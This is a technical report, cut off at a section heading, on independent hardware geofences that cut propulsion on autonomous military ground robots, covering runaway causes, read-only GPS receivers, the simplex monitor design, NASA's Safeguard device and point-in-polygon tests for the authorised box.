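# Independent Geofencing and Propulsion Cut-Off for Autonomous Military Robots

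## The danger of a runaway military robot and the parts of the proposed safeguard

A military robot is an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft controlled by a distant operator, an on-board computer, or both. A limiter is a small electronic safety device, separate from the robot's driving computer. It uses navigation satellites to track the robot's position, compares that position with an area a commander has authorised, and cuts power to the wheels, tracks or propellers if the robot is about to leave the area. The radio stays on so that people can still find the stopped robot, look through its cameras and send it commands.

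The device is a kind of geofence, a boundary set in coordinates that triggers an automatic response when a vehicle nears or crosses it. Many civilian drones have a geofence, usually in the same software that flies the aircraft. The proposal for military robots puts the geofence in separate hardware because the driving software may fail.

### The parts of a ground robot

Armies call the land version an uncrewed ground vehicle, or UGV. Most have wheels or tracks because of mechanical simplicity, spare parts and cost, as Jacob Parakilas of the research institute RAND Europe explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*. A battery or an engine supplies the drive power, and a controller regulates it in response to electronic throttle and steering commands. On a basic model, a person sends those commands from a handset. The control link, which is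 either a radio connection or a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the vehicle, carries the commands to the vehicle and camera pictures back.

A robot that can drive itself also has an autonomy computer. It takes data from cameras, laser scanners, motion sensors and often a satellite receiver, works out which ground is passable, plans a path, and issues the throttle and steering commands that a person would otherwise give. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, began a programme called RACER in 2021 to write such software for rough country. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the result as a "stack" of algorithms, datasets and neural network models that users can load onto any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. A fault in one stack could therefore appear in vehicles of very different weights.

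Military robots differ in weight and in what they carry. The Ukrainian VATAG hauls two tonnes over a range of 100 kilometres, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s VATAG Ground Robot Can Now Travel for Up to 12 Hours*. RACER's heavy test vehicle weighs 12 tons and is 20 feet long, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). In October 2025, US Army engineers paired it with the M58, an explosive line that a rocket throws across a minefield to blast a lane. Other robots carry guns. A US Army photograph from April 2026, in DefenseScoop's *Vehicle recovery mission*, shows a Hunter Wolf robot on watch with a remotely operated .50-calibre machine gun.

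### Who steers, and who approves fire

Operators still normally drive military robots remotely, watching video and steering the whole way, which requires an unbroken control link. Parakilas describes how easily this link breaks. Enemy jamming, weather or terrain can interrupt a radio link. A cable resists jamming but limits the robot's distance from its operator, and a blast or shrapnel can sever it.

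Waypoint following depends less on the link to the operator, because the operator enters a list of coordinates and the computer steers from each to the next. David Roberts, who heads the British arm of the robot maker ARX Robotics, told Business Insider that most ground robots in Ukraine are remotely controlled and drive themselves only for certain functions, such as following coordinates after the connection to the operator drops. The Indonesian daily Jawa Pos relays the interview in *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan, Medan Perang Hadirkan Tantangan* (2026) and adds that Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation platform, is offering money for supply robots that can return to base on their own when communications fail.

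With autonomous movement, the operator specifies a task and an area, and the autonomy computer chooses the path. If the robot is armed, a person may still have to approve each shot, but nobody approves each turn the loaded vehicle makes. Roberts said that no company had yet operationally deployed robots that accept a destination from a command system and travel there without anyone controlling each movement, but expected such robots within one to two years.

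### How far armies have got

Ukraine publishes monthly counts of ground-robot missions from its battlefield software, DELTA, starting with 7,511 for January 2026. TechRadar's *Ukraine is getting ground robots to carry out one of the riskiest* (2026) gives 19,940 for July, and the defence ministry's releases differ from that by a few dozen either way. The newest monthly figure is 31,398 for October, in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). By comparison, dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026) gives a little over 2,900 for November 2025. The monthly figures in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) add up to about 171,000 missions from January to October.

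These numbers call for caution because units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend the points on equipment. This gives them an incentive to record successes, but not to record a robot that wandered off. Most of the missions are also supply runs and evacuations of the wounded, not attacks. But purchases also indicate rapid growth. By 20 August the state had contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots in 2026, nearly twice the total for all of 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026).

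Russia also uses ground robots, though the evidence on how many is poor. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports a separate tally by Ukraine's General Staff of 3,213 since 2022. Both figures can be right only if they count different things. The Pentagon wants to increase its stock of autonomous weapons of all kinds from thousands to millions, according to Military Times' *Recap* (2026) of the Army's October conference.

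The clearest public example of robots moving autonomously while a human approves fire is a test on 15 October 2026 at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command had asked whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops and look for enemy forces. Four RACER vehicles took part, three of them carrying a drone. An operator received a simulated warning based on satellite images and assigned the team its mission. The operator set the route just by marking a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles then found their way with their own sensors. One vehicle went first, stopped halfway up a hill when its software detected a possible target, and waited. Two more came up the track to cover it. A simulated rocket then struck a target about 300 yards away, and the last vehicle moved forward.

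Each detection reached the operator as a cropped image, and the operator had to approve the shot, according to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. Jason Gregory, a DARPA adviser on the trial, said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, "All the mobility, all the movement, all the detections, all of that is autonomous." The trial was a demonstration on a firing range with some two dozen official visitors, and OKDiario notes that nobody has published its hits, failures or response times. DARPA planned a further test with soldiers for December.

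### How a robot leaves its area

In this report, a runaway is a robot that leaves its planned area while its motors still have power. It need not be fast or violent. For example, a supply cart that misses its turn and continues steadily towards a village is a runaway.

One cause of a runaway is a fault in the driving software. Off-road ground lacks most of the cues that a street gives a computer. Mike McGinty, who runs the British robot firm Digital Concepts Engineering, said in *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan, Medan Perang Hadirkan Tantangan* that a line on the ground might be a hole, a log, a burn mark, a shadow, a crocodile or a person. A computer that mistakes a burn mark for a track will follow it smoothly. A planning program may also freeze and leave the last throttle command in force.

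A lost link can also leave a remotely driven robot running out of control if its designers have not provided a timeout that halts it. If they have provided waypoint following instead, the robot is designed to keep moving, which is sensible for a vehicle under fire. But no operator can stop it while the link is down, even if a second fault occurs in the map or the steering.

A wrong position can also send the robot off course. If the satellite receiver reports a point 200 metres west of where the robot really is, the autonomy computer steers east to correct the error, and the robot ends up 200 metres east of its route while all its onboard readings show it in the right place. Heavy jamming of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is common at the Ukrainian front. In the autumn 2026 offensive that the retired Australian general Mick Ryan (2026) describes, Ukraine's 3rd Corps set up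 radio beacons on the ground to keep its aerial drones flying.

An operator with one robot and a good video link will probably notice if it runs away, but this is harder with several robots. A large part of autonomy's appeal to armies is that one soldier can supervise several machines. If an operator looks at four vehicles in turn for 15 seconds each, every vehicle goes unwatched for 45 seconds at a time. At 5 metres a second (18 kilometres an hour), it covers 225 metres in that time. With ten vehicles, the gap is 135 seconds and the distance is 675 metres.

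In practice, operators divide their attention less evenly than that. At Fort Knox, two vehicles drove forward while the lead vehicle waited for orders about a possible target, so the operator faced the hardest decision while other machines were moving. The operator had not chosen the exact path either, so could not tell at a glance whether a swing to the left was a detour around a ditch or the start of a fault. If a vehicle's reported position is wrong, the map display does not help, because its icon comes from the same false coordinates.

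How often any of this happens is unknown. The Ukrainian counts cover missions but not strays, and TechRadar notes that the military has released neither loss figures nor distances for the wire-laying robots it describes. The case for a limiter therefore rests on the mechanisms above and the size of the possible harm, not on a record of accidents. The case is weaker for the typical Ukrainian robot of 2026, which a person controls throughout, than for the kind of vehicle that DARPA tested. RACER's programme manager spoke of sending robots 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory in place of human scouts, which is too far for anyone to chase the vehicle and press its emergency stop button.

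### The safeguard from position to stop

The limiter first determines the robot's position from satellite signals. Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its place in orbit, and a receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a point on the ground if the receiver had a perfect clock, but a clock error of one microsecond shifts every distance by about 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, height and the error of its clock.

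Suppose a supply robot has to follow a farm track. Before it sets off, someone with the authority loads the limiter with the corner coordinates of an authorised box, the closed area within which the robot may move. Here the box is 3 kilometres long and 300 metres wide. The limiter's read-only receiver supplies positions and takes no commands or settings from the autonomy computer. Several times a second, the limiter calculates whether the latest position lies inside the box and how far it is from the nearest edge, and for most of the trip it does nothing else.

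Halfway along, the autonomy computer mistakes a strip of burnt ground for the track and turns north. At 40 metres from the edge the robot reaches the warning boundary, and the limiter signals to the operator and the autonomy computer that it should turn back. The operator is busy with another vehicle, and the faulty software carries on. At 15 metres the robot reaches the stop boundary. There the limiter cuts the drive power, for instance by opening a switch between the battery and the motors, and the robot comes to rest short of the hard boundary, the edge of the box that it must never cross. (The distances are only illustrative. Speed, slope and the error in the position all change them.)

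Mobility cut-off stops the robot's propulsion but keeps power to the radio, the position report and selected sensors. The operator can still see the stopped robot's location and a live picture from its camera, check whether people are nearby and what it ran into, and decide with others what to do next. A switch that cut all power would leave a vehicle that had stopped transmitting, perhaps with a loaded gun on it, somewhere near its last known position.

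The comparison works the same way whatever sent the robot north, so the limiter doesn't have to model the fault or see the road, but it does need an accurate position. A false satellite signal can cause both the limiter's receiver and the robot's own to report a wrong position, and a RACER vehicle can drive without GPS in places where a limiter has no position to compare. The limiter therefore needs a separate rule for missing or doubtful positions.

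Unnecessary stops can also cause harm, and commanders will not keep a limiter that often causes them. Parakilas writes that the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the Ukrainian front. If a limiter wrongly halts an evacuation robot there, it strands a wounded soldier in the open, and somebody has to restore the drive or go out to fetch him.

The box also limits only where the vehicle goes. A robot that has stopped as it should can still fire a heavy machine gun well over a kilometre past the hard boundary, and a drone launched from the robot can fly out of the box unless it carries its own limiter.

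## What makes the limiter independent, and what a read-only receiver is

A limiter is independent of the autonomy computer if no single fault can both drive the robot out of its permitted area and prevent the limiter from cutting the power. To check this, a designer has to confirm that the limiter has its own processor, software, satellite receiver and antenna, power supply, stored boundary, and wire to the power switch. A separate casing does not make the limiter independent, because the limiter can still rely on the autonomy computer for any of these.

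### What sharing each part would let through

If the geofence program runs on the same processor as the autonomy program, a frozen or overheated chip stops both, and nothing is left to cancel the last throttle command. Better programming does not remove this risk. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that fault protection inside the application, even when backed by a mathematical proof, leaves a machine vulnerable to errors in the operating system, the microprocessor, and the middleware that passes data between programs.

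A second processor helps less if it runs the same software. Suppose both computers use the same library to convert latitude and longitude into metres. An error in that library could send the robot off its route and also give the limiter the wrong distance to the boundary. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a paper on geofencing for ground vehicles, lists the autonomy faults that can carry a vehicle over a boundary: gaps in perception, drift in the estimated position, stale or mismatched maps, planner failures and degraded actuation. A limiter without cameras, road maps or a planner does not contain the code where most of these faults arise.

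A separate receiver and antenna matter because a wrong position can itself cause a runaway, and a limiter sharing the faulty receiver would still locate the robot well inside the permitted area. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA's RACER software drives without GPS or premapped routes. On a vehicle running that software, the limiter can easily have a satellite receiver that the autonomy computer never uses.

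A small battery inside the limiter, charged from the main battery, keeps the limiter running when the voltage on its supply circuit dips or the circuit is switched off. The voltage dips when motors on the same circuit draw a heavy current, as they do when the robot climbs or gets stuck. Without its own battery, the limiter may then reset and spend several seconds restarting while the robot moves. If the autonomy computer can switch circuits off to save power, a software fault could also cut the limiter's supply.

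The limiter also needs its own copy of the boundary. If it reads the boundary from the autonomy computer's map, one corrupted file can shift the route and the boundary together.

The limiter needs a dedicated wire to the power switch. A stop message sent to the autonomy computer would fail if that computer had frozen. A stop message sent to the motor controller over the vehicle's shared data cable could also fail, because a faulty computer can flood the cable with messages and block it.

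A limiter mounted on a robot cannot be fully independent of it. The limiter's computer and the robot's computer are exposed to the same heat, vibration and shellfire, and if both use satellite positions, they depend on the same satellites. A shared condition matters only if it can leave the robot moving and the limiter unable to stop it. A mine that destroys both computers and the drive motors does not create this risk, because the robot can no longer move.

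### Three meanings of "read-only"

"Read-only receiver" can mean a receiver that transmits nothing, one that sends data along a one-way wire, or one whose settings nothing on the robot can change. Each property guards against a different fault, and a limiter needs all three.

Every ordinary satellite navigation receiver is passive, meaning that it only receives signals and does not send replies or use a network. The limiter can therefore still determine its position when the control link drops, whereas a stop command from the operator's station would not get through. The receiver also gives an enemy no signal to trace, although the robot's own radio still does. Passive reception does not protect against a faulty autonomy computer, or against false satellite signals, which the antenna picks up if they are on the right frequency.

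One-way wiring protects the receiver from commands. A typical receiver module has a serial port with two data lines, one that sends positions out and one that takes commands in. A computer can use the command line to restart the receiver, change its settings or replace its firmware. The limiter's builder therefore connects only the output line and leaves the command line disconnected, or ties it to a fixed voltage so that electrical noise cannot be mistaken for a command. An optical isolator is stricter. An LED on the receiver's side flashes the data to a light sensor on the limiter's side, and nothing can travel back because the sensor emits no light. The same part can pass the limiter's position to the autonomy computer for comparison without letting that computer send commands back.

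Because the receiver is read-only, the limiter cannot request a garbled message again or send a restart command to a stuck receiver. Each message therefore needs a timestamp and a checksum, a number calculated from the contents that no longer matches if a digit changes. The limiter can restart a stuck receiver by switching the receiver's power off and on, but a receiver that keeps its settings in temporary memory will then return to the factory defaults.

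Locked settings prevent that, as well as other deliberate or accidental changes. For example, many receivers can freeze the reported position while the measured speed is below a threshold, which stops a parked vehicle from appearing to wander on the map. If the threshold were 2 metres a second, a robot moving at walking pace could leave its box while the limiter kept receiving the old position. Another setting selects the datum, the reference model that ties coordinates to places on the ground. A receiver set to an older regional datum instead of the one GPS uses can report a position 100 metres or more from the true one.

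To lock the settings, a technician writes them to permanent memory at the depot and then disables further writing, for instance with a pin on the memory chip that only a physical plug can release. The stored box needs the same lock, because a correct position is useless if a software fault has moved the boundary. Who may open the lock is a question of command authority, covered in a later section. Before departure, the crew can park the robot on a surveyed point and check that the limiter reports the right coordinates. One-way wiring and locked memory are ordinary electronics, and the argument for them here is based on how receivers work, not on a field trial.

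### Why a geofence inside the autopilot is not enough

Commercial geofences on civilian drones typically run without this separation, as software with the autopilot on the same sensors, processor and operating system. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues explain in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that such a geofence fails if the autopilot does. Stevens and Atkins (2016) call this design "single-string" in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, meaning that every function relies on one set of hardware and software.

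Stevens and Atkins also describe two products of the time in which whoever controlled the autopilot controlled the fence. Drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI did not enforce no-fly zones when flying in a mode without satellite positioning. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, let the pilot of a multi-rotor drone override the fence. It then kept setting new fences, each 20 metres further out, until the drone was 100 metres past the original line, where it ordered a landing. A hobbyist may want this freedom, but on a military robot the autonomy computer takes the pilot's place, and a fault there could produce the same override.

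Military aircraft have flown out of their operators' control before. Dill and colleagues cite an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered the protected airspace around Washington. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, shows a drone that flew away from Fort Huachuca, an Army post in Arizona, and ended up at Bergen Peak in Colorado. A separate geofence would have helped in such cases only if the geofence still had a correct position and its own means of ending the flight.

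Several designs have a separate monitor but rely on the vehicle's own autopilot or motion controller to act. The module that Stevens and Atkins simulated had its own sensors, processor and software, but it corrected the pilot's commands and passed them to the autopilot's controller, which drove the motors. They noted that it had no kill switch and suggested adding one for an aircraft that stops responding. Ancel (2022) describes a later NASA monitor that chooses a response to a predicted violation and triggers a change of autopilot mode. In one arrangement in *PCARNN-DCBF*, the geofence sends requests to the vehicle's motion controller, which turns them into braking and steering.

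These designs allow a gentler response than a power cut. *PCARNN-DCBF* recommends the smallest deviation that keeps the vehicle inside the geofence, so a car might turn along the boundary without stopping. But a gentle response needs a working controller. At the warning boundary, the limiter gives the autonomy computer a chance to respond this way before the limiter cuts the power.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

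The limiter is a form of the simplex architecture, in which a simple, thoroughly checked part constrains a complex part that nobody can check fully. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" described this architecture as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance control system.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) divides the Simplex architecture into three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller can do less, and often only stops the machine. A safety monitor tracks the machine's state and decides when to switch between them. On a robot with a limiter, the autonomy computer is the high-performance controller and the limiter is the monitor. Cutting the drive power serves as the safe controller.

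The monitor allows any movement, however odd, as long as the robot can still stop inside the hard boundary. This keeps the monitor small. An engineer can work through a program that compares a point with the edges of a polygon, but not everything a neural network might do with a picture of burnt ground.

A ground robot suits this scheme better than most machines because stopping is usually a safe state. Nesti and colleagues tested their system on a rover and on a pendulum that falls over unless a controller balances it, so the pendulum's fallback had to be a working controller. Without motor power, a multi-rotor drone falls but a tracked vehicle stops, although it may roll on a slope or stop under fire.

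Spacecraft engineers use related methods called run-time assurance. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes a filter between the autonomous controller and the vehicle that passes safe commands and modifies unsafe ones, as well as a switch to a backup plan that can still complete the mission. According to the paper, a guardrail's effectiveness depends on which level of the control system it can reach. The limiter acts at the lowest level, the drive power, so commands from higher levels cannot bypass it, but it cannot complete the mission from there.

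Arranging a machine in this way does not prove that its parts are independent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that the safety case must still address shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory. It also calls for evidence that the monitor detects the hazard early enough and that the fallback keeps the machine safe.

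### Safeguard, NASA's separate geofence

NASA's Langley Research Center built a device like this, called Safeguard, for small and midsize drones (Young, Dill and colleagues, 2017, *SAFEGUARD*). Before the flight, the operator loads the boundary coordinates and a few figures on how the aircraft moves. During the flight, Safeguard continuously compares the aircraft's position with the boundaries. It gets the position from its own combined GPS, inertial and altitude unit, which the autopilot does not share.

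Safeguard has two outputs, warning and terminate, each of which reads either "compliant" or "violation". The warning output usually goes to the autopilot, which can then turn the aircraft back. The terminate output goes to a separate mechanism, such as a parachute release or a switch that cuts motor power, because the off-the-shelf autopilot may have failed. For flights in about 2020, NASA built a simple companion device that ended the flight when the terminate output read "violation" (NASA, 2020).

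Before take-off, the device patented in *Assured Geo-Containment System for Unmanned Aircraft* (Dill, Smalling and colleagues, 2019) keeps the aircraft on the ground by disabling propulsion if the boundary is invalid, the flight plan would cross it, or the navigation or power system is unhealthy.

#### How NASA checked the software

The Safeguard team followed NASA's rules for Class B software, a category for mission-critical, uncrewed space flight. Under these rules, the team had to write detailed requirements, assess risk, and carry out extensive verification and quality assurance. Dill and colleagues call the process similar but not identical to the standard for airliner software.

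The team also used formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a procedure gives the right answer for every possible input. One of Safeguard's methods for deciding whether a point lies inside a polygon draws a straight line outwards from the point and counts the edges it crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd. The team defined such functions precisely in a proof-checking program and proved many of the steps correct, including the test for whether the line crosses a given edge. This work exposed awkward shapes that ordinary testing could have missed. Safeguard also runs a second method, which counts how many times the boundary winds around the point.

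Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs hold for numbers of unlimited precision, while a computer rounds numbers. With a common 32-bit format, for example, a latitude of 48 degrees can change only in steps of about 40 centimetres. The team compared the working code with the formal description on 500 polygons with 200 test points each, and checked that any point where the two disagreed lay very close to an edge. A rounding error at the edge does little harm if the margin is several metres wide.

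#### Keeping the boundary data correct

Even a program with no bugs will enforce a boundary that was entered incorrectly. If a clerk types a latitude as 48.521 instead of 48.512, one corner of the boundary moves by a kilometre. A check of the polygon's shape may not catch the mistake, because the polygon can still be closed with no edges crossing.

Young and colleagues therefore used the aviation industry's rules for navigation data, which require evidence on seven qualities: accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. Traceability means that an auditor can follow each change back to the person or organisation that supplied the data. Timeliness means that the data apply to the period of use, which on a battlefield might be a few hours. Assurance level is the degree of confidence that nothing has corrupted the data in storage or transmission. It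 has three grades, and the team assumed the strictest, which corresponds to software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous event.

For a military robot, these rules would require a second person or program to compare the loaded box with the commander's original. The limiter could display the box it has stored, so that the comparison also covers the loading step.

#### The nine design considerations

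Young and colleagues list nine considerations for a reliable drone geofence. The last column of the table extends them to ground robots.

| Consideration | What NASA asks for on a drone | Equivalent on a ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | A check that boundary data are valid, current and secure | Rejection of an altered box or one drawn for yesterday's route |
| Position data | Enough data to estimate position at all times, with enough accuracy to avoid a breach | A separate receiver, and a rule for when it has no position |
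| Situational awareness | Continuous knowledge of position relative to the limits | Distance to the nearest edge on the operator's screen |
| Detection | Monitoring of every boundary, with time left to act | A test against every edge, several times a second |
| Pilot alerting | Fast alerts that allow for transmission and human reaction | Alerts that allow for an operator who is watching another vehicle |
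| Avoidance | A means of keeping the aircraft inside at all times, allowing for link delays if the pilot must act | A power cut that does not wait for the operator |
| Collateral damage | Allowance for parts flung beyond the limit | A wider margin for explosive loads |
| Interference | No loss of performance from interference inside or outside the aircraft | Shielding from the robot's own radio and motors |
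| Dependencies | An account of reliance on satellites, autopilot, power and data links | The check of shared parts described above |

The avoidance and dependency criteria together rule out most built-in geofences, because a geofence that needs the autopilot to act cannot keep the aircraft inside the boundary when the autopilot has failed.

### Designs on the borderline

**Two receivers on one antenna.** A designer may save space by splitting one antenna's signal between the limiter's receiver and the autonomy computer's. A torn cable or a layer of mud can then block the signal to both, so this design does not meet the definition of independence. However, the usual result is a missing position, which the limiter can detect, rather than a false one, and an error specific to one receiver will still not affect the other. Some antennas contain an amplifier powered through the cable. If the autonomy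 computer's receiver supplies that power, a fault there can cut off the limiter's signal. There is little reason to share an antenna on a vehicle large enough for two.

Nesti and colleagues ran their neural network and safety monitor on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides a computer into isolated compartments. The monitor's compartment also held the sensing and motor control, so the neural network's commands had to pass through it. This design blocks many software faults and attacks, but a failure of the chip, its power supply or the hypervisor can affect both programs. Nesti and colleagues argue that separate computers need duplicate hardware, which may be too large, heavy or power-hungry for small machines. That argument is weak for military ground vehicles. Young and colleagues estimated that a rugged Safeguard could measure about 1 by 2 by 3 inches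 and weigh 8 ounces, which is negligible on a robot that hauls two tonnes.

Even if all the hardware is separate, the limiter is not independent if the autonomy computer chooses the coordinates of the geofence box. A planner that mistakenly routes the robot through a village could draw the box around that route, and the limiter would allow the trip. The limiter can be independent if the autonomy computer only relays a box that the commander's equipment has signed digitally. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and any change to the coordinates makes it invalid, so the autonomy computer cannot alter the box undetected. It could still fail to deliver the box or deliver an old one with a genuine signature, so the limiter also needs to check a serial number and an expiry time.

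Stevens and Atkins ask whether the aircraft manufacturer, the autopilot team or a third party should develop and certify the geofence. A company that supplies both the driving software and the limiter may reuse code or repeat a misreading of the specification, even on separate hardware. It also has a commercial reason to make the limiter tolerant, since each stop makes its driving software look worse. But an outside supplier knows less about how the vehicle brakes, which the limiter must take into account to cut power in time. Young and colleagues thought a small set of figures on vehicle behaviour might be enough for drones. If so, the vendor could supply the figures and another company the limiter. If one company must supply both devices, the army can reduce the risk by requiring different programmers, no shared code and tests by an outside body.

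### Does a second device add failures of its own?

A limiter can fail either by not cutting the power when it should or by cutting it when it should not.

Independence matters because a fault that makes the robot run away could also disable the limiter. Suppose the driving system runs away on one mission in 1,000, and the limiter fails to act one time in 100. If the failures are independent, a robot escapes once in 100,000 missions. If one runaway fault in 20 also disables the limiter, perhaps through a shared power supply, a robot escapes about once in 17,000 missions, almost six times as often. The robot is still safer than it would be without a limiter, unless people start to rely on the device. A commander might send a robot closer to a school because it has one. A failed limiter gives no sign of trouble on a normal mission, so crews would have to test the actual power cut before departure.

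Wrong stops are likely to be more common, partly because a careful designer makes many of the limiter's own faults trigger a stop. In the patent by Dill and colleagues, the device issues a warning if it loses one of two navigation sources while the other still shows a safe position. It ends the flight if the remaining source shows an unsafe position or if its power system fails completely. If a limiter wrongly halted one mission in 500, the 31,398 missions that Ukraine recorded in October 2026 would have included about 63 wrong stops, compared with about 31 runaways at the rate assumed above. Both rates are invented, and people steer most of those robots. Stranding two robots for each runaway caught may be acceptable beside a village but unacceptable when a robot is evacuating the wounded under fire.

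Settling the matter requires measured failure rates. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) write in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that it is hard to assess how well run-time monitoring and similar techniques work. Safeguard produced no false alarms or missed detections in one series of drone flights, but its prototype used commercial hardware, and Young and colleagues say they had put little effort into making it rugged. On a ground robot shaken for hours by rough terrain, a loose connector could cause more wrong stops than any error in the boundary program.

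## How the authorised operating box is drawn and how wide its margins must be

The limiter stores the authorised box as a list of corner coordinates and compares each new position with it. Receivers report latitude and longitude in degrees, so the limiter converts every position and corner into metres east and north of a reference point. At 48 degrees north, a thousandth of a degree is about 111 metres of latitude but only 75 metres of longitude. For a box a few kilometres across, the limiter can then treat the ground as flat. Longer edges can be ambiguous. On an east-west edge 15 kilometres long at that latitude, a line that is straight in latitude and longitude is up to 5 metres from the shortest path over the ground. Whoever draws the box can remove the ambiguity by adding corners along the edge.

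### Deciding whether a point is inside

For example, a roughly L-shaped field has six corners, given in metres east and north: A (0, 0), B (200, 0), C (200, 80), D (80, 80), E (120, 200) and F (0, 200). Point P at (50, 120) is inside the field, and point Q at (140, 120) is outside it, in the notch between the two arms of the L.

Ray casting draws a line due east from the point and counts the edges it crosses. The line passes between inside and outside at each crossing, and its far end is outside, so an odd count means the point is inside. Only two edges cross the line 120 metres north. Edge D–E meets it at 80 + (120 − 80) × (120 − 80) / (200 − 80) = 93.3 metres east, which is east of P, and edge F–A meets it at 0 metres east, which is west of P. The count for P is one, so P is inside. Both crossings are west of Q, so its count is zero and Q is outside.

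The winding number is the net number of full turns that an observer at the point makes while watching someone walk once around the boundary. An observer inside the boundary makes one full turn, while an observer outside turns one way and then back, for a total of zero.

A program can count these turns without measuring angles. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) describes how PolyCARP, a NASA library of polygon algorithms used for drone geofences, does this. The program divides the plane into four quadrants centred on the point and records which quadrant each corner falls in. An edge that stays in one quadrant scores 0. An edge that passes to the next quadrant scores +1 if it runs anticlockwise and −1 if clockwise, and an edge that goes to the opposite quadrant scores +2 or −2. Each unit represents a quarter turn, so four units in the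 same direction make one full turn.

| Edge | Crosses the line east of P | Quarter turns around P | Crosses the line east of Q | Quarter turns around Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | No | +1 | No | +1 |
| B–C | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| C–D | No | 0 | No | −1 |
| D–E | Yes | +1 | No | −1 |
| E–F | No | +1 | No | 0 |
| F–A | No | +1 | No | +1 |
| Total | 1, inside | 4, inside | 0, outside | 0, outside |

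(Titolo and colleagues' text lists 0 as well as 4 as a sign that the point is inside, which appears to be a misprint.)

#### Why run both tests

Ray casting can go wrong when the line passes exactly through a corner, because two edges meet there and a poorly written program counts both or neither. For example, the line east from a robot at (50, 80) runs through corner D and then along edge C–D. The usual fix is to count an edge only if one end lies above the line and the other lies on or below it. Only D–E then counts, and the program correctly places the robot inside.

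The quadrant method can give the wrong answer when an edge passes close to the point on its way to the opposite quadrant. The program must work out which side of the point the edge passes, and a rounding error can give the wrong sign. Scoring −2 instead of +2 changes the total by four, which turns "inside" into "outside". Titolo and colleagues modified the program to return either an answer that rounding cannot have changed or a warning. The modified and original programs agreed on random points. The modified program always gave a warning for points very close to an edge, and the share of needless warnings approached half as the points moved closer.

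A limiter that runs both tests can treat a disagreement between them as a fault. A disagreement matters little close to the hard boundary, but in the middle of the box it suggests damaged memory or a programming error, which is a good reason to stop the robot. Dill, Young and Hayhurst (2016), in *An Assured Safety Net Technology for UAS*, checked the inside-or-outside functions of Safeguard, NASA's drone geofence, which runs both tests. The functions gave no wrong answers for 1,000,000 random points in a simulation with one permitted region and three forbidden ones. Stevens, Rastgoftar and Atkins, in *Specification and Evaluation of Geofence Boundary Violation Detection Algorithms*, compare ray casting with an alternative that cuts the area into triangles and checks each one.

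Running both tests does not catch a wrong corner, because both use the same list of corners, and it does not reliably catch corners listed in the wrong order. If a clerk swaps two neighbouring corners of a square, the boundary crosses itself like a bow tie. The winding number is +1 in one half and −1 in the other, and ray casting counts an odd number of crossings in both. If the program treats any nonzero winding number as inside, the two tests agree everywhere even though the box is wrong. They disagree on a star drawn in one continuous line. *Inaccessibility-Inside Theorem for Point in Polygon* (2010) gives a winding number of 2 for a point in such a star, while ray casting counts an even number of crossings from the star's centre.

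The limiter therefore needs to reject any polygon with crossing edges when the crew loads it. The direction in which the corners are listed also matters. *Dual perspective method for solving the point in a polygon problem* (2020) gives the rule that a winding number greater than zero means inside. If the corners were listed clockwise, a program that followed this rule literally would classify every point in the box as outside, and the robot would never move.

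### The hard, stop and warning boundaries

The limiter also needs the distance to the nearest edge. P is 41 metres from edge D–E and Q is 40 metres from edge C–D, so distance alone cannot distinguish a robot well inside the field from one well outside it. The limiter has to combine the distance with the result of the inside-or-outside test.

The hard boundary is the polygon itself. In Safeguard it stays fixed for the whole mission, and Dill and colleagues count any crossing of it as a system failure. The stop boundary lies inside it, at the greatest distance the vehicle could still travel after the device orders a stop, which NASA writes as ε. Safeguard treats an aircraft that crosses the stop boundary as no longer under anyone's control. The warning boundary lies further in, at ε times a factor greater than one that the operator chooses before the flight.

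Because ε depends on speed, the stop and warning boundaries shift inwards when the vehicle speeds up and back towards the hard boundary when it slows down. The limiter recalculates ε from the current speed and compares it with the distance to the nearest edge, so it does not have to redraw any polygons.

### The margin for a ground vehicle

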